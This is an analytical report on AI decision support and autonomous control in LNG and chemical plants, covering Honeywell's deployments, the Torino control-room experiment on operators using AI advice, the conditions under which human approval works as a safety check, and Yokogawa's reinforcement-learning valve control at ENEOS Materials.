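Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. Frederic Robert of TotalEnergies said the warnings let operators cut steam use in time to keep the compressor running, according to Control's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). By June 2026 his colleague Thomas Klein was reporting an average gain of about 18 minutes, but he confirmed only that operators had acted on at least two of the alerts. Two successful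 interventions in about a year could easily be worth the cost, since Honeywell says a single unplanned outage costs more than $2 million, but they are too few to show how reliable the warnings are.

TotalEnergies and Honeywell have not published the number of false warnings, which matters at least as much as the number of correct ones. A high accuracy figure can hide false warnings when the events being predicted are rare. A model that makes a forecast every 15 minutes for six months makes about 17,500 forecasts. If only five pressure drops occurred in that time, a program that never gave a warning would be right 99.97 percent of the time but useless. An assistant that gave 50 false warnings and five correct ones would still be more than 99 percent accurate, but operators would soon stop paying attention to it.

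Klein reported that the refinery dropped a model that predicted when the coker's drums would fill. It was 75 percent accurate, but the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions that the model did not cover. Another model predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning, also with about 75 percent accuracy, and Klein considered it promising. He had been sceptical of AI before the pilot and concluded that it was useful on the coker but would need continuing support.

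Operators at Port Arthur still did most of the work. They had to judge whether a warning was real, choose which equipment could do without steam, and cut off its supply. If the assistant gave no warning, they still had the ordinary alarms, so the tool is fairly safe to try as long as operators do not start to treat a lack of warnings as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### What Experion Cognition can do by itself

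Honeywell had wanted its software to do more than advise for some time. In June 2025 its design director, Graeme Laycock, described planned software agents that could "monitor and perform actions", according to Control's *Digital Cognition fuels collaboration at Honeywell*. A demonstration that November included an intermediate step. Control's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) reported that an operator could tell the assistant to reduce a feed rate if a certain temperature was reached. The assistant would ask for confirmation, so the operator would approve the action before knowing exactly when it would happen.

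The resulting product, Experion Cognition, has three main agents. One looks for faulty sensors, including those whose readings have frozen or drifted but set off no alarm because they remain within their normal range. Another uses machine learning to find unusual patterns across connected parts of the plant. The third follows fixed rules that engineers wrote for known conditions.

A small language model supplies the agents' knowledge by reading the plant's written procedures and turning them into automated instructions. If no procedure exists, the software asks an engineer what to do. Hams stressed that the system does not invent its responses during an upset, because AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. The plant's experts verify each situation beforehand. *Beyond Traditional Control*, by the analyst firm Verdantix, likewise described Honeywell's agents as generating recommendations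 and building rule-based workflows. Much of the "autonomy" may therefore consist of conventional rules that AI helped to write, which engineers can check like any others.

Hams did give one example of closed-loop action, in which the software can automatically replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. For the separator with the frozen level sensor, it could estimate the level from the inflow and outflow and send that estimate to the level controller.

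The estimate would soon become inaccurate, though. Suppose the separator holds 20 cubic metres, 60 cubic metres of liquid pass through it every hour, and the outflow meter reads 1 percent too high. Liquid then builds up by about 0.6 cubic metres an hour, or 3 percentage points of real level. The controller keeps the *calculated* level at 50 percent, so an alarm that uses the same value never sounds. After about 12 hours the real level reaches 85 percent and the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, trips the plant.

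Replacing a reading is therefore a sensible way to gain time for a repair, but someone has to know about the fault and fix it. Limiting each replacement to an hour or two would prevent most of the danger. Hams said the system keeps every critical safeguard in place, but did not say whether it has such a limit.

### What happened at Borouge

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, agreed in June 2025 to work with Honeywell on an AI-driven control room. Saudi Gulf Projects' *Borouge and Honeywell to develop AI-powered autonomous operations to accelerate growth* (2025) called it the industry's first for full-scale, real-time operation. The companies held trials at Borouge's Ruwais site that year. On 7 January 2026, Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept in a live plant (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026).

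Borouge said the results indicated the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, reduce downtime by 20 percent and cut operating costs by up to 15 percent. These are not measured gains, and Borouge did not explain what it meant by efficiency, what it compared the trials with, or how long they lasted. A short trial could hardly have measured a change in downtime, because unplanned shutdowns are too infrequent.

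Honeywell launched Experion Cognition on 9 June 2026 and said it would go on sale in the third quarter. According to Honeywell (2026), the software makes recommendations and "automated decisions" and can act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Jim Masso, who runs the company's process automation business, said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". But in the same release Honeywell called the Ruwais project a proof of concept, and Borouge planned only to demonstrate the technology further and consider where else to use it. The claim to be the petrochemical industry's first is also doubtful unless it refers to a whole control room, since AI had already controlled a distillation column in Japan.

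Neither company said in these announcements whether an operator at Ruwais had to approve each action. Laycock's explanation, in Control's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), is consistent with two arrangements. He said the software carries out changes "OK'd by the user", which would make it advisory AI, since it would act only with approval. He also said users can pause it, review what it plans to do and then let it act or not, which would make it supervised autonomy if it acts unless somebody pauses it.

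The software may well allow both, with a different setting for each kind of action. It would be reasonable, for example, for it to replace a drifting sensor value automatically but ask permission before cutting the feed. The companies have not published which actions the agents took without approval, how many they took, or how often operators stopped or reversed them, so outsiders cannot judge what Borouge tested. They also have not said whether Borouge changed the number of people in the control room.

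ADNOC Gas, also in Abu Dhabi, tried the sensor and anomaly agents in late 2025. That trial is closer to LNG, but Honeywell again reported only a potential reduction in downtime. Honeywell's current offer for LNG plants is more conservative than the word "autonomous" implies. In its *Autonomous LNG*, conventional procedural automation carries out start-ups, while the Operations Assistant provides guidance and predictions and shows progress.

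No independent evaluation of STELLAR, the Operations Assistant or Experion Cognition appears to have been published. The closest is the account from engineers at TotalEnergies, because they run the unit and discussed a model they had abandoned.

### Control from the shore at Yggdrasil

Companies also use "autonomous" in a different sense, for plants with nobody on site. Aker BP is building three platforms for its Yggdrasil oil and gas project, more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, and plans to start production in 2027. Two will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to run the third without people some of the time. Staff will operate all three from a control room in Stavanger.

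Siemens Energy supplies the platforms' control systems, and Gerhard Koch, a vice-president there, described the project in POWER. The partners want start-up to take one press of a button and are designing the platforms to use AI for jobs such as spotting anomalies and planning shifts. But Koch calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision and expects human operators to keep the final authority.

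Yggdrasil therefore moves the people who make decisions to shore without replacing them. Its staff will be safer there, and helicopter trips will be necessary only for hands-on work. However, they will be too far away to notice the kind of signs that people on site saw and heard at Freeport.

### Why companies keep a person in charge

Koch objects to handing over control mainly because some AI gives a slightly different answer each time. That may be harmless in a written report, but it is a risk in a plant, where engineers need to know what the system will do. This is a good argument against letting a language model improvise during an upset, but a weaker one against AI in general, because engineers can freeze a model so that the same readings always produce the same output. People also vary, and Hams put the difference in performance between shifts at 10 to 25 percent.

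Koch also wants operators to be able to trace, audit and verify every decision. Software could do part of this better than people, since it can record every reading it used and every command it sent. But a complete log of a neural network's inputs and outputs doesn't show why it took an action, and investigators would need to know that to prevent a repeat.

Accountability is harder to automate. In BIC Magazine, the US refiners' trade association lists it among the things that skilled people bring to a plant, along with insight and empathy. The company is responsible for an accident either way, but a named person with authority has a reason to be careful and can explain a decision afterwards. This only works if that person can properly judge the AI's advice. An operator who has two minutes to approve a recommendation and no other source of information can't do that, and is mainly there to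 take the blame if something goes wrong.

Koch also cites regulation as a reason, but it justifies less than companies sometimes imply. The US attendance rule for LNG plants does not require human approval of every action, and a company that insists on it may do so because it does not yet trust the software. That caution seems reasonable after trials as small as the one at Port Arthur, where operators had acted on only a handful of warnings.

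### Why they want less human involvement

The most common argument for more automation is that experienced operators are leaving. Hams said about 40 percent of the industrial workforce would retire within a decade. LNG Industry criticizes LNG plants' dependence on individual operators' experience as "personality-driven". PETRONAS had the same concern when it turned its best operators' habits into rules. These problems are real, although the people describing them are usually selling a product.

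Workload is the better argument against requiring a person to approve every action. According to Hams, an operator can supervise hundreds of variables while the plant is steady but can actively follow only three to five during a start-up or an upset. Manual interventions may also rise from a few an hour to hundreds. At 200 an hour, the operator has 18 seconds for each one. Nobody can seriously assess an AI's recommendation in that time, so requiring approval would either slow the response or lead operators to approve recommendations without thinking.

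Hams also said that human factors contribute to 40 percent of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns. AI would not necessarily prevent all of these, because equipment also failed in many of them and automation creates its own mistakes, such as a wrong rule or a calculated value that nobody checks.

It is more practical for experts to approve types of action in advance, with limits on their size and duration, and for the operator to approve only unusual or irreversible actions. Honeywell's description of Experion Cognition is compatible with this. The experts would have time to think, which the operator often does not, but they would have to foresee the situation, which did not happen in Freeport's hazard study.

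The two sets of reasons also conflict. Honeywell promises that its software will let less experienced operators run a plant as if they had a veteran's knowledge, and Klein found alarm guidance most valuable for new staff. But new staff are the least able to recognise bad advice, and if they follow the software for years, they may never gain the experience needed to overrule it. Keeping a person in charge is a much weaker safeguard if that person knows only what the AI has taught them, so it matters how operators perform when software advises them.

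## Experiments on operators working with decision support

Human supervision makes a plant safer only if the operator notices when the software is wrong and can still run the plant without it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives reasons to doubt both. Later experiments have tested parts of her argument, but not the part that matters most for AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. In a gas plant, the control system holds a separator's level through months of normal running, and the operator has to deal with a frozen sensor. These tasks are rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets practice for them from routine work.

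An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching automatic controls may perform like a beginner when taking over. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing it.

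Operators also lose their knowledge of the process when they don't use it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Many operators now close to retirement started work at about the time Bainbridge was writing, and their successors may never have had the same practice in running a plant by hand.

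Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from closed-loop AI during an upset doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

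The most important point for AI is that an operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because companies install the software to weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Suppose an AI uses 200 readings to choose a feed rate of 412 tonnes an hour. An operator would probably reject 600, but has no way to tell whether 405 would have been better.

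Automation can still make a plant safer even if its operators lose skill. Suppose, for illustration, that people have to take over ten times a year and fail 1 percent of the time, which gives one failure every ten years. If AI cuts the takeovers to one a year but loss of skill raises the failure rate to 5 percent, there will be one failure every 20 years. But a company cannot assume that its operators' failure rate will stay the same after automation.

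*Ironies of Automation* relies mostly on reasoning and cites few experiments. In one, from 1980, computer assistance made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the usual remedies of training, procedures and automation, which all try to limit how much people's behaviour varies but would rarely work if people didn't adapt them to the situation.

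### The Torino experiment

The Politecnico di Torino and its partners tested decision support in a simulated control room, using a design described in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The 92 volunteers were on average 25 years old and mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some PhD candidates and professors. One partner, the Danish company Hugin Expert, sells the software that the team used to build part of the AI.

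The simulated plant reacts methanol with air to make about 10 tonnes an hour of formaldehyde solution. It has six sections and 80 alarms, including some irrelevant ones to distract the operator. The team divided the participants into four groups, each with a little more support than the one before:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
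| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each participant trained for up to an hour, then faced three faults in order of difficulty, with 15 to 18 minutes for each fault. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list the hazards in *Experiment data* and have released the recordings for others to analyse.

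The first two faults affected the methanol storage tank. As a pump draws methanol out, nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls and the tank can implode. In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup and slow the pump while it started up.

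The third scenario was much harder. A temperature controller failed, and adjusting the cooling water by hand did not help. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to repair the equipment. The participant then had to keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms went off.

### How the AI chose its advice

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain the AI, which had two parts. One was an influence diagram, a model that links readings, possible faults, actions and their costs. The team built it largely from the physics of the process. For each possible action a, it calculated the expected utility

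EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

The AI recommended the action a with the highest expected value, calculated by summing P(h | e) × U(a, h) over every possible plant state h. P(h | e) is the probability of state h given the readings e, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a in that state.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the nitrogen supply has failed and a 95 percent chance that a sensor is wrong. Suppose also that doing nothing during a real failure would cost $1 million, while switching to the backup costs $2,000 either way. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $50,000, so the AI recommends the switch even though the supply is probably fine. The staff at Marshall should have compared a rupture with column separation in the same way.

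The other part used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to choose an exact value. In the first scenario, the influence diagram recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the learned program narrowed this to 5.6. Engineers can read the influence diagram but not the learned program, and the diagram limited what the program could recommend. If the program had proposed 9, the screen would have shown only the range.

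The AI could name a fault before the alarm sounded. Participants had to click a button to accept its suggestion and then make the change themselves, so the AI was advisory.

### Faster reactions but similar outcomes

Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the AI's suggestion box. The team timed 21 people in each, with these average results in seconds:

| Scenario | First action, no AI | First action, with AI | Correct adjustment, no AI | Correct adjustment, with AI |
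|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2 | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3 | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with AI took their first action much sooner in the first two scenarios. They also made the correct adjustment sooner on average, but this difference was statistically significant only in the second scenario. In the third, neither difference was significant.

Nearly all the time saved came before the first action. In the second scenario, the AI group started 203 seconds earlier and finished 207 seconds earlier. In the first, it started 169 seconds earlier but finished only 80 seconds earlier, so it lost 89 seconds of its lead after the first action. The AI seems to have worked mainly as an earlier and more specific alarm. A company might get much of the benefit from better fault detection without any recommendations.

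The effect on safety is less clear. Abbas and colleagues found that the two groups brought the plant back under control about equally well and with similar consequences. The AI group had fewer alarms, opened fewer displays and followed the prescribed actions more accurately.

The same paper gives the group *without* AI the higher score for overall performance. This is hard to believe, because the paper bases that score on recovery time and reports that people with AI recovered faster. The team's separate analysis also favours the AI group in the first two scenarios. A lower score may be better in one of the analyses, but the papers do not explain the conflict.

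In the third scenario, overall performance was no better with AI. Abbas and colleagues report that participants with AI struggled to recover the plant during the flood of alarms and to follow the exact values the AI recommended. The AI's initial advice, to adjust the cooling water by hand, also did not solve the problem. The team had considered modelling the whole process infeasible and had built a smaller model for this scenario. The AI helped least in this scenario, where participants needed it most, which is a common problem with software that works from known faults.

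### Did people understand less?

Poorer understanding of the situation could offset the benefit of faster reactions. During each scenario, researchers asked participants what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected next, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower. The researchers suggested that people relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the full procedures took longer but learned more about the fault.

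That explanation is plausible, but the comparison was unfair. Researchers asked the AI group about the AI's suggestion, such as whether it was clear, as well as about the plant. They also asked this group the first question as early as the second minute, instead of around the sixth, because the AI's suggestions came early. People who have had four minutes less to look at a problem will probably understand it less well. The groups' ratings of their own awareness on a questionnaire did not differ significantly.

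According to another questionnaire, the AI also did not reduce participants' overall workload, though it did make them less frustrated. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) have since measured heart rate, skin temperature, sweating and pupil size in 41 participants. These measurements can show strain, but not whether someone would have rejected bad advice.

### Where extra support did not help

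Colouring the alarms by priority made the clearest difference. Group 1, which had no colours, rated the help it got in telling urgent alarms from minor ones at 2.2 to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 in the other groups. Low ratings are unsurprising from a group without that help, so its behaviour is better evidence. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, reports that group 1 reacted more slowly, opened more displays than necessary and sometimes chose the wrong procedure because it could not tell which alarm was critical.

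Moving the procedures from paper to a screen did not significantly change how helpful people found them. In the second scenario of Amazu and colleagues' experiment, group 2, which had paper procedures and coloured alarms, gave its procedures the highest average rating, 4.57. The AI group's average was significantly lower, at 3.98. But some people in that group followed the AI and hardly used the procedures, so the lower rating does not mean that AI made the procedures worse. In the third scenario, ratings fell in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly.

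Having both AI and procedures caused its own problems. Many participants preferred the procedures and turned to the AI only when they ran out of time. Some tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI. Others missed the AI's suggestions, or followed them but skipped essential steps.

Participants also failed to follow human advice. In the third scenario, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but all of them kept responding to the other alarms too. Operators would probably respond the same way to an AI that recommended ignoring most of the alarms on the screen, even if the recommendation were correct.

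Simple design faults also mattered. One participant accidentally shut down the simulated plant because the buttons for closing a window and for an emergency shutdown were both blue. In a real LNG plant, that mistake could stop production for days.

Amazu and colleagues observed that participants often forgot to click the button for accepting advice. The button did not operate any equipment, so participants could follow the advice without clicking it. These omissions matter for a rule that people must approve AI actions, because the clicks would have been an unreliable record of human decisions even though a person made every change by hand.

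### What the experiment could not test

In the experiment, the team treated the AI's recommended values as ideal and measured how far participants departed from them. Larger departures were associated with slower recovery, and participants who trusted the AI more tended to react faster. Both findings are expected when the advice is good. The experiment did not test whether participants would notice if the AI was seriously wrong, in which case the most trusting might have done worst.

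If human approval is tested with the same statistics as any other protection layer, people would have to reject 29 independent, deliberately wrong recommendations in a row before a company could credit their approval with making accidents ten times rarer. The Torino experiment included no such trials. The closest was the advice that failed in the third scenario, but the procedure containing it then told people to call the supervisor.

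Each scenario also lasted less than half an hour, the time after which Bainbridge says attention fails. The participants had just finished training, wore eye-tracking glasses and knew that something was about to go wrong, unlike a night-shift operator who has watched a steady plant for three months. The experiment therefore cannot measure skill loss, boredom or a takeover after long monitoring, and it probably overstates how well human supervision would work in practice.

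Using students could bias the results in either direction. Experienced operators might gain less from the AI because they already know what to do, but they might also be better at recognising bad advice. Students may follow the AI more readily because they have little experience to rely on, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for new staff. Participants were not in danger or responsible for real equipment, so they had less reason to hesitate or panic.

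Every participant faced the faults in the same order, so tiredness could partly explain the poor results in the third scenario. For the ratings, the team left out two people per group whose answers had large gaps and filled the remaining gaps with averages. These choices matter less than the lack of wrong advice in the experiment, but with 21 people in a group they could change a borderline result.

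### Evidence from power plants and grids

Other research on control rooms has similar gaps. Abbas and colleagues summarise a nuclear experiment in which software helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for an abnormal situation. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent, but the participants were again students. The drop in errors with generally helpful software also can't be used to estimate how many errors remain when the software is wrong.

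In scenario tests, another nuclear system that automated the early response to emergencies cut the number of tasks by 95 percent. That gives operators far more time for the remaining tasks, but it also removes nearly all the practice they would otherwise get, unless the company replaces it with training. The system's designers acknowledged that it relied on fixed rules and still needed rigorous testing.

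*Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, describes AI-based tools that grid companies already use in working control rooms, not just in simulators, including GridOptions at TenneT. Renewable energy has made congestion more frequent and safety margins narrower, so operators have more information to deal with and less room for error. These pressures make AI advice attractive but also leave operators less time to check it.

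Some researchers want software to supervise the operator as well. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether data on operators' behaviour can predict if they will respond correctly to an alarm. Abbas and colleagues propose a model that uses control-room records to estimate whether an operator is likely to fail, and then offers to automate the recovery. This could help an overloaded operator, but the operator would hand over control when least able to judge the offer. The software could also mistake someone who is rightly taking time to think for someone who is struggling.

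### When approval is a real check

Requiring approval can do harm as well as good, because people sometimes reject correct advice. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the chance that the operator catches a wrong one, and r the chance that the operator rejects a good one. If H is the cost of carrying out a wrong recommendation and h the cost of blocking a good one, approval is worthwhile when

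w × c × H > (1 − w) × r × h

Suppose the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, and the operator catches half of its mistakes but also rejects 3 percent of its good advice. In 1,000 recommendations, the operator blocks 10 bad ones and about 29 good ones. Requiring the operator's approval therefore reduces overall harm only if carrying out a bad recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as blocking a good one. Nobody has measured these rates in an LNG plant, so these numbers are only illustrative.

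Requiring operator approval may not be worth the trouble for a small setpoint change within safe limits, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Approval makes sense before restarting a pipeline after an unexplained loss of pressure, even if the operator catches only some of the errors, because a mistake could do enormous damage and an hour's delay does little harm. In a fast upset, a mistake could also do serious damage, but waiting for approval may itself cause the accident, so an automatic trip is a better safeguard.

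An operator's approval is a real check if the operator has time to think, information that does not come from the AI, enough skill to use it, and permission to refuse. The controllers at Marshall had permission to refuse but lacked independent information.

Better AI can also make human approval less effective. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator sees 20 per shift, the operator will meet one bad recommendation every 50 shifts on average. By then, approving has become a habit, so the operator may be more likely to approve each mistake, even though the AI makes fewer of them. The plant could still be safer overall, but the company should attribute the improvement to the AI and not also claim full credit for the human check.

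This evidence makes it hard to justify requiring a person to approve every action. Such a rule spreads the operator's attention over hundreds of minor decisions and leaves less for the few important ones. The evidence better supports requiring approval only for unusual or irreversible actions, provided that the limits on all other actions can protect the plant without the operator.

### Designs that might help

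Alarm priorities are the best supported of the design measures in the Torino experiment, and they need no AI. Early warnings also helped people react to the two simpler faults. The team added a visible acceptance button after participants became agitated without one. They reported that the button helped, but did not test this in a controlled comparison.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that the AI delay its suggestions so that operators first use their own judgement and ask for help if they need it. This might preserve their skills, but it could also lose the time the AI saved. A compromise would be to show the warning at once and the recommended action only on request. Amazu and colleagues also recommend confirming whether an action has worked, because participants who were unsure sometimes abandoned the correct procedure. Neither recommendation has been properly tested yet.

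Bainbridge proposed that when a person must check software's decisions, the software should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. It should also fail obviously and report its own unusual corrections as well as unusual readings, so that it does not mask a growing fault. In a gas plant, for example, an alarm might sound when a valve has to open much further than normal to hold the same level.

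Operators could keep up their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A company that finds this too risky or expensive would need a simulator instead. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to the live system to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Instructors can safely include wrong recommendations in a simulator and record how many the operators catch, which would also supply the missing figure for c.

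Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should cover general ways to investigate a problem as well as fixed responses. Operators who rarely have to intervene get almost no practice, so they need more training as automation improves. The company may therefore have to spend more on training at a time when it expects to save on staff.

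## AI in direct control at ENEOS Materials and the Fadhili gas plant

A closed-loop AI system has controlled two valves on a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. It is the longest-running known case of a learned system directly controlling part of a chemical plant.

The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber that was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022. Yokogawa supplied the AI. Almost all the evidence comes from these companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the most recent account, so the successes are probably better documented than the problems.

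### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. Distillation separates a mixture by heating it so that the substances that boil more easily rise as vapour and the rest stay liquid. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances it is mixed with, so small disturbances can spoil the product.

Waste heat supplies part of the energy and steam supplies the rest. Steam costs money, so the company wanted to use as much waste heat as it could while keeping the liquid level in the column stable. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said operators used to do this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Rain and snow made this harder by suddenly changing the air temperature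 around the column.

According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's control system and with advanced process control. Yokogawa (2022) gives general reasons why such attempts fail. PID controllers perform poorly when several disturbances occur at once or targets keep changing. Advanced process control relies on a mathematical model, which may not track the process when liquids vaporise quickly, the feed changes a lot or the equipment changes.

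The two valves also interact. Suppose one admits waste heat and the other steam. Opening the waste-heat valve boils off more liquid and lowers the level, so someone has to close the steam valve a little, by an amount that depends on the weather and the feed. If each valve had a separate control loop, each loop would keep reacting to the other's corrections.

Model predictive control is designed to coordinate several valves, though, and the companies have not published which designs they tried or how those failed. They compared the AI with manual control, not with a new conventional controller built with 18 months of effort. The case therefore shows that AI could do a job that this plant's conventional controls did not do, but it does not rule out that another conventional controller could do it.

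### Learning to fill a tank

In reinforcement learning, the program receives a score after each action and learns which actions lead to high scores. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement learning method called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) in 2018. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes an experiment in which KDPP, a simpler forerunner, controlled water flowing through three tanks.

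A pump sends water to the top tank, from which it drains into the middle tank and then the bottom one. The AI had to hold the bottom tank 30 percent full by adjusting a valve at the top. The water takes time to arrive, so a controller that closes the valve only once the level is right will overfill the tank.

The "state" consisted of six readings: the three levels, two flows and the valve's current opening. Every two seconds the AI chose one of five actions, which were to change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. Its reward was

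R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level in the bottom tank. A perfect level earned 3 points, a level of 20 or 40 percent earned 2, and an empty tank earned nothing.

The aim is to collect the most reward over time, not just at the next step. The best achievable total from a state s, called its value, satisfies

V*(s) = max_π Σ π(a|s) × T(s′|s, a) × [r + γ·V*(s′)]

The sum runs over every action a and next state s′. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, T is the probability that this action leads to s′, and r is the reward for that step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, for example, a reward 20 steps away counts for 36 percent of its full value, which is enough for the AI to benefit from closing the valve early.

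Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps. The AI finished learning after 30 trials, or 6,000 decisions, which took about four hours. Takami and colleagues ran the experiment ten times giving the AI one set of readings per step, and ten times giving it four sets per step, taken half a second apart.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
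| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| AI, one set of readings per step | Did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| AI, four sets of readings per step | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The better AI opened the valve fully at the start and began to close it before the level reached 30 percent, which nobody had programmed it to do. The version with one set of readings failed, probably because a single set does not show how fast the level is rising.

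The PID controller was slower but ended up closer to the target. The team tuned it with a 1942 method known for producing overshoot, so it might have settled sooner with different tuning. The AI was trained on only one task, filling an empty tank to a fixed level. The experiment is good evidence that the AI can learn quickly on real equipment, but weak evidence that it outperforms a well-tuned PID controller.

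### Why it needs so little data

Reinforcement learning often needs huge numbers of trials, partly because early results are misleading. A program that always switches to whichever action looks best can swing from one bad policy to another. KDPP limits how far the policy may move at each update, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its simplest form, this kind of limit gives

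π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) × e^(η·Q(a))

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a and η sets how boldly the program learns. Suppose it currently opens or closes a valve with equal probability, and the latest trial suggests that closing is better by 2 points. With η = 0.5, the probability of closing rises to 73 percent, not 100. If the trial was a fluke, the next few can correct it.

The "kernel" in the name refers to how the program estimates the value of a new state from similar states it has already visited. At a level of 29 percent, for example, it uses what it learned at 28 and 30 percent.

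The "factorial" part deals with the number of valves. With five possible moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations of moves, and ten have nearly 10 million. If the program can treat the ten valves separately, it has only 50 moves to evaluate. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a related algorithm that splits up the actions this way, and reports tests of it on a simulator of an entire chemical plant.

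In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, one of FKDPP's inventors, said the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials because Yokogawa built its knowledge of plant control into it. This makes FKDPP less general than the term "AI" suggests, but that is a sensible limitation for an algorithm that only has to control plants.

Even 30 trials would be too many on a working column. At the operators' old pace of one decision every 15 minutes, the AI would need two months to make 6,000 decisions, and much of the product would be unsaleable. The AI therefore learned on a simulator, so "little data" means few simulated trials. Building the simulator still required someone who knew the column well.

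### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020 and took 18 months. The companies built the simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, and FKDPP practised on it. They have not published the reward formula, but it had to balance a steady level against the use of steam. A made-up example shows how:

R = 10 − |L − 50| − 2·S

Here L is the level in percent and S is the steam flow in tonnes an hour. Holding the level at exactly 50 with 3 tonnes of steam scores 4. Letting it drift to 52 while using 1.5 tonnes scores 5, so the AI would learn to accept the drift. If the formula gave steam half that weight, the two would score 7 and 6.5, and the AI would learn to hold the level at 50. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, who helped develop the algorithm, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. Anything the engineers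 leave out of the formula, such as wear on a valve, does not lower the AI's score.

Next, engineers reviewed what the AI had learned. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they sent it back for more training. They also checked it against past plant data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. The data covered a year, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a set of Japanese government case studies from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. This check can reveal an absurd command but, like a search through past alarms, it can't show how the column would have responded.

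The team then ran the AI on live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended valve openings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have made about 17,500 decisions. This was a rare chance to measure how often experienced operators reject an AI's advice in a real plant, and how often they are right to, but ENEOS Materials has published neither figure. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model, but their trust does not show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

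The companies let the AI set valve openings directly only after that. They kept it within rule-based limits and left the alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active, so the AI was, as Sakura put it, "never the only safety barrier". They also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off and return to the ordinary controls.

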